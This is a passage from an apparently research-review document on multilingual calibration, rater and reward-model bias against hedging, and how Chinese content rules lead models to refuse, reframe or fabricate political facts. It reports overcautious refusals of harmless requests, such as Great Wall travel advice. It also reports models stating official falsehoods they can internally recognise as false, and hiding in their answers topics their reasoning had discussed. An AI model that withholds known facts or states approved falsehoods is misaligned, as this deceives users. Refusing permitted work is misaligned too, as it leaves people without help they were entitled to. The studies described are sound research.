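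Fine-tuning can also make a model less certain. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), LoRA training on Arabic data spread out the answer probabilities of models that had been well calibrated, with almost no gain in accuracy. The effect was strongest in Qwen3 4B. Preference training tends to cause the opposite problem, overconfidence. However, the models in this study were trained on a language task rather than a set of values, and the study used only 100 questions per language. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also covers calibration in several languages, but it examines general instruction tuning.

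A model's confidence on the survey questions can't fill the gap, because those questions have no right answer. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) finds that JEV, a model that chooses between options without writing text, was less confident in Arabic than in English. Lower confidence might be a useful warning that the model has less evidence to go on in Arabic, but it doesn't show that JEV's probabilities match the range of opinion in Saudi Arabia. Researchers could check that by comparing the probabilities with Saudi respondents' answers in the World Values Survey or the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion poll.

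## How raters and languages change the way a model expresses doubt

Most users see only a model's words, so they judge its confidence largely by how much it hedges. Preference training can change how much a model hedges even if its probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Kiribati, and raters compare the answers "It's South Tarawa" and "I think it's South Tarawa, but I'm not certain." If raters usually pick the first, the reward model learns to score unhedged answers higher, and the tuned model writes more of them. Raters can teach a model to avoid hedging in this way even if they never say they dislike it. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

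### Do raters like certainty or dislike doubt?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias at several stages between human rating and the finished model. They examined four datasets that the OpenAssistant project used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The raters seemed to dislike doubt more than they liked certainty.

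These differences are small, and the answers also differed in content, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers for other faults. The reward model showed a much stronger bias. The team used it to score different openings to the question "What is the capital of X?" Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, a gap of 5.89 means a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain opening to the hedged one. The test may exaggerate the bias, because a bare opening such as "I think it's" is unlike the full answers the reward model was trained on.

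In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model did the opposite.

### Reward models and confident wrong answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took good and bad answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each that differed only in the confidence score at the end. One copy had a score of 7 to 10 and the other had a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

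The effect on calibration is less clear. According to the paper's summary, ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of its 12 comparisons for Llama 3 8B. The last column below assumes that a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, in which case its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

| Test of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy before and after RLHF | ECE before and after | Implied average confidence |
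|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, with reasoning | 55% → 74% | 0.44 → 0.26 | 98% → 99.6% |
| School maths, direct answer | 12% → 11% | 0.86 → 0.88 | 98% → 99% |
| Science, direct answer | 87% → 91% | 0.09 → 0.07 | 97% → 98% |
| Misconceptions, direct answer | 41% → 47% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 87% → 89% |

Stated confidence rose in all four rows, but accuracy rose more in three of them. The model's stated confidence was already very high before RLHF, so a reward model's bias could add little to it.

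Newer reward models are still biased against hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to knowledge, reasoning and maths questions. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the right answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

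The penalty for hedging a wrong answer does the most damage. Suppose a hedge costs a points of reward when an answer is right and earns b points when it is wrong. A model that is right with probability p gains from hedging only if

(1 − p) × b > p × a.

If hedging lowers the reward for a right answer by as much as it raises the reward for a wrong one, hedging increases the expected reward whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. But if hedging lowers the reward for wrong answers too, it reduces the expected reward however unsure the model is.

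The newer reward models favor confidence somewhat more when they have identified the right answer. Fein and colleagues also had each one choose between labels of low, medium and high confidence. In the best model, the choice had a correlation of 0.35 with whether it had identified the right answer. In the OpenAssistant model that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had tested, the correlation was almost zero. Fein and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train assistants, so it is unknown how much of the bias an assistant would learn.

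Current open models hedge too little to warn readers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again without a key detail, such as Geronimo's name in a question about his tribe. The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

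Overall, the models didn't hedge 75% of their wrong answers. They hedged 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. The study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether preference training caused them to hedge so little.

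More hedging would not improve a model's calibration if it were unrelated to real doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found about twice as much "performed" hesitancy in model-written text as in text by human experts or non-experts.

### Hedging and reliance in five languages

Linguists have long observed that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and that German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether models follow these habits. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and asked them to express their confidence in each answer. Every prompt contained five example expressions of certainty and five of doubt.

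GPT-4o used strong expressions of certainty in 80% of its Mandarin answers, 53% of its German ones and 42% of its English ones. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were hedges. The next table compares how often GPT-4o was wrong with how often readers relied on strong wording.

| Language | All answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Readers relying on strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|
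| English | 19% | 11% | 66% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 55% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 62% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 79% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | not tested |

Strongly worded answers were wrong more often in languages other than English, but so were answers overall. The higher error rates for strongly worded answers may therefore reflect weaker knowledge or language skills as much as careless wording.

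For the last column, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions in both English and the other language, with only the opening of the model's answer, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Because the same people read both languages, differences in personality or nationality can't explain a difference in reliance between the languages.

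The German speakers relied less on strongly worded answers in German than in English, while the French speakers treated expressions of confidence much the same in both languages. The Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English when the answers expressed any level of confidence, even a hedge, so a hedge in Japanese gave them less of a warning than its English translation.

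Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of being misled by multiplying the error rate of strongly worded answers by the rate at which readers rely on them. For GPT-4o, this risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. But the estimate leaves out hedged answers, and strongly worded ones made up at most 41% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers. Hedged answers are more common in Japanese, and readers take them more seriously there, so a full comparison would need to include them.

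An answer with no expression of confidence can still come across as confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 people in the United States, who relied on these plain answers and on emphatic ones almost equally, nearly 90% of the time. They relied on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

Misplaced certainty can also affect people's later decisions. In a 50-round game with other participants, one group saw five confident errors among the first 20 answers, while another saw five hedged answers that turned out to be right. In the later rounds, when the wording was reliable, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second group 98%.

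### One uncertain answer in English and Japanese

Suppose a model gives South Tarawa as the capital of Kiribati with 60% confidence, and is right on 60% of the questions it answers with that confidence. It could write "I'm certain it's South Tarawa", "It's South Tarawa" or "I think it's South Tarawa". In Japanese, the third version could end in "to omoimasu", an everyday phrase for "I think".

The table shows how many of 100 readers would, on average, rely on a wrong answer. The rates for strong wording come from Rathi and colleagues. The other rates are invented, though the higher rate for a Japanese hedge matches the direction of their findings.

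| Wording | English readers who rely | English readers misled | Japanese readers who rely | Japanese readers misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 66% | 26 | 79% | 32 |
| Plain | 80% | 32 | 80% | 32 |
| Hedged | 20% | 8 | 40% | 16 |

In this example, a hedge protects readers in both languages, but a literal translation misleads twice as many Japanese readers. A model could do better by following Japanese usage more closely, keeping "to omoimasu" for answers it is fairly sure of and writing "I don't know this well, so please check" for doubtful ones. The wording would differ from the English, but readers would learn the same thing about the risk of error.

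Matching local style can also remove information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and hedges 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. One local version adds hedges to 60% of the unhedged answers, whether right or wrong, because hedging sounds polite. Another drops 80% of the hedges because local readers prefer directness.

| Version | Hedged answers that are wrong | Plain answers that are wrong |
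|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 19% |
| Polite | 35% | 19% |
| Direct | 68% | 28% |

In the polite version, hedged answers are hardly more likely to be wrong than answers overall, 30% of which are wrong. In the direct version, a hedge is still a good warning of error, but most wrong answers no longer have one. All three versions have the same factual knowledge and would score the same on an accuracy test.

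### Calibration outside English

A model can hedge usefully in a language only if its internal confidence tracks its accuracy in that language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured this relationship for eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used two human-translated multiple-choice tests covering more than 100 languages and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The ECE figures below come from the smaller test, which covers 15 languages.

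| Model | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Seven of the eight model families were better calibrated in English, with Olmo3 the exception. LLaMA3 was generally underconfident in other languages. Building a model to work in many languages doesn't by itself make its confidence reliable, since Aya was built that way and was overconfident in all of them.

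A low ECE doesn't make a model useful in a language either. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was 0.08, better than in French or German, but the model answered just 27% of the questions correctly, barely above chance.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues suspect that post-training focused on English is partly responsible. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared finished models that also differ in their original training text. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119, which could explain why the gap is smaller in Qwen3.

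*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* compares three small base models before and after fine-tuning on general instruction data, most of it in widely used languages. The tests covered up to 42 languages. ECE rose in 10 of the 12 reported comparisons. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on one dataset raised its ECE from 0.05 to 0.32, while accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%. In Yoruba, which the training data didn't include, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

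Fine-tuning in one group of languages can therefore make a model overconfident in another. The experiment used example answers rather than raters' preferences, and it measured probabilities rather than hedging. Even so, a developer who tunes a model for one country should also check its calibration in languages missing from the training data.

### Doubt about facts and balance on moral questions

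"I think the treaty dates from 1951" expresses doubt about a fact. "Some people think adult children must support their parents, while others see it as a choice" describes a disagreement, which a model can report with complete confidence. A program that counts phrases such as "think" and "some people" would treat both sentences as hedging.

Sadi and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring opinion questions separately, according to whether the answer is one-sided. This separation matters even more for preference data from several countries, because much of it concerns contested values. If raters in one country choose more balanced answers about religion, we can't infer from this whether they want a model to admit doubt about a drug dose.

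A reward model might still fail to separate moral questions from factual ones. If raters reward "some say this, others say that" on moral questions, a tuned model could start answering settled factual questions the same way, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and so present a false claim as a reasonable view. Raters who reward firm moral answers could have the opposite effect and make a model state uncertain factual answers with confidence. Both effects are plausible, but none of the studies here tested for either.

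### Whether local raters change hedging

Two large datasets record the preferences of people in many countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a sliding scale. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss their values or controversial subjects in many of the conversations. All the participants spoke English, so PRISM can help compare countries but not languages. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for explaining doubt.

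The second dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons in several languages by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that models can't learn a preference if the answers shown to raters don't differ in the relevant way. When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. Asking it to write four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%, and models trained on such sets learned people's differing values better.

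Raters can't show whether they prefer a hedged answer if all the candidate answers sound equally sure. The prompt for Community Alignment specified diverse values but not different levels of certainty, so any variation in hedging is accidental. Answers that differ in values may also differ in tone, which would make it hard to tell whether a rater chose an answer for its values or its tone.

Reward models can also treat the same content differently in different languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found low consistency across languages in every reward model it examined. One built on Qwen3 was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent with English ones. The researchers suspect that the models' original training text is responsible. A reward model could therefore understate or exaggerate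 a Japanese rater's preference for hedging.

No published study appears to show that preference data from one country or language changes how often a tuned model hedges on facts. The idea that it does is inferred from separate findings that raters of English data disfavour answers that express doubt, that reward models learn this bias, and that people use and interpret hedges differently across languages. Rathi and colleagues found that models hedge more in Japanese, but the models could have learned this from ordinary Japanese text rather than from Japanese raters.

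*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that resources linking expressions of uncertainty to levels of confidence are rare in English and "practically non-existent" in other languages. Researchers could start by counting hedges in Community Alignment's chosen and rejected answers to factual questions in each country, as Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did for English data. That would show whether raters' preferences for hedging differ between countries, but researchers would have to train a model on each country's choices to find out whether those differences affect the answers users get.

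## What state content rules do to a model's answers, and whether the facts are lost or withheld

Raters can make a model sound more certain than it should, but they rarely try to change which facts it states. A government can change this by law, because the content it forbids may include true statements. China's rules are the clearest case of a state requiring developers to teach models certain values, because most countries with national models have no such rules and American federal requirements concern the models that agencies buy.

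### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They don't cover models that companies or universities develop but don't offer to that public.

Article 4 of the Measures requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires companies to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and Article 7 requires them to improve the truth and objectivity of their training data. The Measures don't state which duty comes first when these conflict. For example, an accurate account of soldiers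 killing protesters in Beijing in 1989 would meet the accuracy requirement but could break the ban on harming the nation's image.

Services that can influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies need approval before release, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), and 238 services completed the filing in 2024. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the case.

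The national standard that followed, in force since November 2025, gives more detail on where the rules apply to a model. CSET's translation describes three points, which have different effects on what the model knows.

| Stage | What the standard asks for | Likely effect on forbidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Reject any source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter the rest | The model may never learn them |
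| Fine-tuning | Make safety a main measure of quality, for example by training on risky questions and approved answers | The model may know them but not state them |
| Running the service | Screen what users type with keywords and classifiers | A filter may step in, whatever the model knows |

The standard's criterion for accuracy is that generated content should conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which leaves room for an official account of history to count as accurate.

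### Refusals and errors on 145 political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation.

When the questions were in Chinese, the American models refused less than 3% of the time. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused 10%, Ernie Bot 32%, DeepSeek about 36% and BaiChuan 60%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

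An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek failed this test about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only about 8% of the time.

BaiChuan's 8% may be misleadingly low. The model refused 60% of the questions, so the 8% can't include refusals. If the percentages are shares of all responses, a model that refuses more has fewer chances to be wrong. The last column of the next table corrects for refusals.

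| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT models | under 3% | 6–10% | 6–10% |

On this reading, when BaiChuan answered, it was wrong at least twice as often as the GPT models, and only ChatGLM was about as reliable as they were. If Pan and Xu had already excluded refusals, the third column is the right one to use, and it shows BaiChuan doing as well as the American models. Their scoring method agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so a difference of a point or two means little either way.

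The inaccurate answers took three forms. In a refutation, the model disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way. In avoidance, the model left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites. In fabrication, the model made something up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

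These forms suggest different causes. The answers about Wei and the internet closely match the government's position, so a model could have learned them from approved examples or official text. The answer about Liu doesn't match it, since the government treated him as a criminal and has no reason to want people to think he was Japanese. A model might guess that he was if it lacked the facts because it had read almost nothing about him. Pan and Xu accept that some of the inaccurate answers may be ordinary hallucinations on subjects with little coverage.

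The study is observational, so it can't prove that the rules caused the differences. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and DeepSeek is the only newer Chinese one. The researchers queried the models through APIs, so they may have missed filters that companies add to their apps.

### Rules or training text?

Chinese models might answer differently because of their training data. After decades of censorship, Chinese websites contain little about protests or dissidents, and a model can't provide facts that were missing from its training data. Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the rules in three ways.

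The researchers first repeated the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should do much better in English. These models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the training-text explanation, but weaker evidence against the idea that a model trained on a lot of censored text carries its gaps into every language.

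Newer models show a similar pattern on one narrow subject. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models. Qwen3 Max passed none in either language, and DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. But an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so the test measures political stance more than accuracy. Ko, who scored the answers, is a member of Taiwan's parliament.

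The second comparison used only the 30 questions, out of 145, that Pan and Xu considered less sensitive. The Chinese models refused these much less often, at a rate close to that of the American models. A general lack of skill or money should have affected these questions too. But Pan and Xu had checked that information on the 30 subjects was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Subjects that Baidu covers are also likely to be well covered in Chinese training text, so the result fits both the explanation that facts are missing from the training text and the explanation that the models withhold them.

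The version of ChatGLM tested was released before the Measures took effect, and it refused least of the four models. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

The refusals themselves are better evidence that the rules are responsible. A model that lacks information would normally guess or admit ignorance, and it has no obvious reason to apologise and change the subject. But Pan and Xu's count of refusals also covers admissions of ignorance, because they treated the Chinese for "I do not know" as one of the signs of refusal.

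### State media in everyone's training text

Training text still matters, and it affects American models as well. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with news scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or carried by an official study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so dropping those sites would leave most of the material.

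To see what such text does, the team took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese, and trained separate copies further, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. Each copy then went through the same post-training in English.

After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave more favourable answers about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of training text also made answers more favourable, but less so. One of them, ordinary web text, was a neutral control, so part of the change comes from Chinese text in general. After ten times as much training, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country when asked whether it is an autocracy. The original model and the one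 trained on web text answered that it is an autocracy.

Commercial models can't be retrained in this way, so the team asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. For questions about China, a judge model rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Human raters comparing GPT-3.5's answers chose the Chinese one 75% of the time, but only about half the time on questions unrelated to China. A wider test of 37 countries found the same tendency where governments control the press.

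A favourable answer isn't necessarily a false one, and Waight and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. They found that GPT-4o's answers are usually more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, yet in Pan and Xu's study it refused none of the 145 questions in Chinese. State media in the training text can therefore shift a model's tone without making it refuse. The high refusal rates of the Chinese models need another cause, most likely the state content rules.

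### Evidence that the models know more than they state

A model that has lost a fact should answer correctly only by a lucky guess, while one that is withholding it may sometimes give the right answer. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found the pattern expected of withholding in two Qwen3 models, which often stated falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answered correctly. For example, when asked how government policies had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually replied that the state had always protected them, but in some answers it described restrictions on language and religion.

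These results don't show how often Qwen3 is wrong about Chinese politics in general. The team generated 960 questions, kept the 100 on which Qwen3 32B did worst and used 90 of them for the main test. They also favored questions that produced a mix of true and false answers over ones the model always refused. On the same 90 questions, three larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5, scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty.

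The researchers then asked the models to judge their own earlier answers. When the prompt presented an answer as another model's work, each model could tell its own true answers from its false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an American model without the same restrictions. The models probably could not do this if filtering had removed the facts from their training data.

The results depended on how the question was phrased. When the prompt asked the models whether they themselves had just stated anything inaccurate, Qwen3 32B still did reasonably well, although it admitted to more errors it hadn't made. The smaller Qwen3 VL 8B admitted fault more often after true answers than after false ones. This resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on ordinary questions, where models expressed more confidence in an answer presented as their own. A model's denial is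 therefore poor evidence that it believes what it wrote.

GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the reference facts, and Gemini 3 Flash checked them, so the standard of truth came from American models. This is unlikely to change the result for well-documented events. The findings also cannot show that Qwen3 has kept every relevant fact, because the team chose questions that the model could sometimes answer. Choosing questions this way helps to find facts the model withholds, but it can easily miss facts the model has lost.

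DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the two can be compared. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. Twelve requests, or 1.9%, produced an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This happened most often with questions about law enforcement, politics and history.

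In those 72 cases the model's reasoning clearly identified the topic, and then its answer was about something else. But the keywords came from the question, so finding them in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model had information about what happened. The audit would also count an answer as suppressed if it discussed the topic in different words. It is therefore stronger evidence that the model withheld something than of what it withheld.

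### From refusing to reframing

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but newer Chinese models increasingly give fluent answers that present the official account instead. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can read images. Seven were Chinese, including four successive generations from Alibaba. The researchers asked the models to describe photographs of sensitive subjects or to introduce subjects given by name. Two judge models marked whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the government's account.

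| Model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

One model described a column of tanks in central Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. A program that searches for common refusal phrases detected only 4.6% of such answers.

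Many of these answers were false as well as one-sided. The researchers listed the facts that a good answer to each prompt should contain, and nearly all models left some out. Of the answers that promoted the official account and failed this test, 57% invented or relabelled facts. Of the other failed answers, 13% did so, and most of the rest only left facts out.

The national standard may be one reason for the change. Its list of questions that models should answer includes some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. If a model can decline very few of these questions and must not harm the nation's image, its developer has a strong reason to teach it an approved answer. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

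Part of the rise may come from better image recognition. A model can't give the official account of a photograph it doesn't recognise, and newer models probably recognise more of them. Newer models also write about four times as much per answer, which leaves more room for official phrases. The four models differ in size and design too, so the trend can't be attributed to political training alone.

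The labels are also uncertain. Three human experts often disagreed about which answers promoted the official account, and both judge models missed more than half of the answers that a majority of the experts identified. The Chinese models promoted the account 3.2 times as often as the other two models according to one judge's labels, but only 1.6 times as often according to the other's.

### Two kinds of confidence in one model

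These findings make calibration harder to measure. On an ordinary factual question, the probability a model assigns to its answer and its later judgement of that answer both estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. But on a forbidden subject, training has rewarded the model for giving an approved answer, so a high probability may mean only that the answer is approved.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about forbidden subjects. It gives a true account 30 times and a false official one 70 times, and it had a 95% probability of writing each answer it gave. Later it reads the same answers as if someone else had written them and estimates the chance that each one is true.

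| Confidence signal | Answers | Confidence | True | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer as written | 100 | 95% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Later judgement, probably true | 34 | 80% | 27 of 34 (79%) | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Later judgement, probably false | 66 | 5% | 3 of 66 (5%) | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The model is badly overconfident by the first signal, with an ECE of 0.65, but almost perfectly calibrated by the second. Both results are correct, but readers of the answers see true and false accounts stated with equal certainty. A developer could therefore give a very misleading picture of the product by reporting only the second result.

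The comparison could also help show whether the facts were lost or withheld. If filtering had removed them before training, the model would have nothing to check the official account against, and its later judgements should be little better than chance. If fine-tuning had taught it to withhold them, its later judgements should stay informative even though its written answers are wrong, which is what Casademunt and colleagues found.

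But they asked for true-or-false verdicts and didn't compare stated probabilities with the share of answers that were right. No published study seems to have measured ECE on forbidden subjects with both signals. The numbers in the table are invented, and a real model's later judgements could be informative but overconfident.

### Omissions in Western and Russian models

Models from outside China also leave things out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared about 156,000 answers from 14 American, French, Israeli, Chinese and Russian models in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each prompt asked the model to describe one of 2,371 political figures.

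Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but they were unevenly distributed. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. Companies apparently take the most care with politicians from their own country, whether or not the law requires it.

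Omissions are harder to measure because there is no agreed list of what a short biography must contain, so the researchers compared the models' answers with each other. If at least 80% of the models included an accusation that a person had committed a certain crime, such as a war crime, leaving it out counted as an omission. The researchers applied the same rule to human rights and development goals, and to praise as well as blame. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan left out the most. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted something about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look open.

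The three models with the most omissions also wrote shorter answers than most, which could explain some of the result. Most of the models were Western, so under the 80% rule a Western view of a person may count as the complete one. For people born in China, the models agreed on a crime in only nine of 57 cases, far too few to rank the models. All the models date from 2024.

American models also sometimes apply other countries' speech laws. The Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all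 five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any requests.

These refusals show that a model can pick up a government's limits without being subject to them. If American models have absorbed some of the same limits as Chinese models, comparing the two understates the effect of content rules. The refusals don't show that the models withhold facts about Xi, because writing a flyer isn't answering a factual question.

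### Whether the damage spreads to other questions

Training a model to state falsehoods about Tiananmen might also make it less reliable on chemistry or tax. Becker and colleagues found that training a small model on claims it didn't know made it guess more on unrelated subjects. Training on a false official account could have a similar effect, because the model would also be learning to state something its earlier training doesn't support.

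The tests closest to politics suggest that most of the harm is limited to the topics the rules cover. Pan and Xu found much smaller differences on their less sensitive questions. In the DeepSeek audit by Qiu and colleagues, none of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, lost its keywords. Twenty topics are too few to be strong evidence, because even if the true rate were 11%, about one in ten sets of that size would have no cases by chance. But there were also no cases among the 37 topics on technology, science and the environment in the main set.

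Yang and colleagues also included images that were close to politics but officially acceptable, such as the standard portrait of Mao. Chinese models promoted the official account for 3.5% of these, compared with 18.4% of the sensitive images. Across all the tests, the Chinese models were no worse than the two non-Chinese models at giving complete and correct facts, failing in about 83% of answers compared with about 89%. The test was strict and covered only political subjects, so it can't rank the models' general knowledge.

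Under these rules, models also refuse some harmless questions, which leaves the user without an answer but doesn't give them a false one. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao triggered the refusal.

The six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared offer a rough check of whether political training harms calibration on general knowledge. After post-training, the two Qwen3 models were less well calibrated than their Llama counterparts but better calibrated than the Gemma ones. If political training had badly damaged calibration in general, the Qwen3 models should stand out, and they don't. Two other results look worse for Chinese models. On the local facts in *MSQA*, Qwen3-Next had twice the ECE of GPT-5.2. In the study by Huang and colleagues, whose counts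 are inconsistent, confident errors rose most in Qwen3-8B. But the models in these comparisons also differ in size, training text and method, so neither result can be attributed to content rules.

A better comparison would change only the political training. The closest example is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity, an American search company, released in February 2025 after retraining it to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that it did about as well as the original on general knowledge, maths and reasoning. So the retraining changed the political answers without clearly harming or greatly improving the model's other abilities.

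The result doesn't rule out harm from the original political training. Further training can remove a behaviour but leave its side effects. The reported tests also measured accuracy but not calibration. The retraining may be incomplete too, since Casademunt and colleagues cite research in which supposedly uncensored versions of models still gave refusals that matched the Chinese government's positions.

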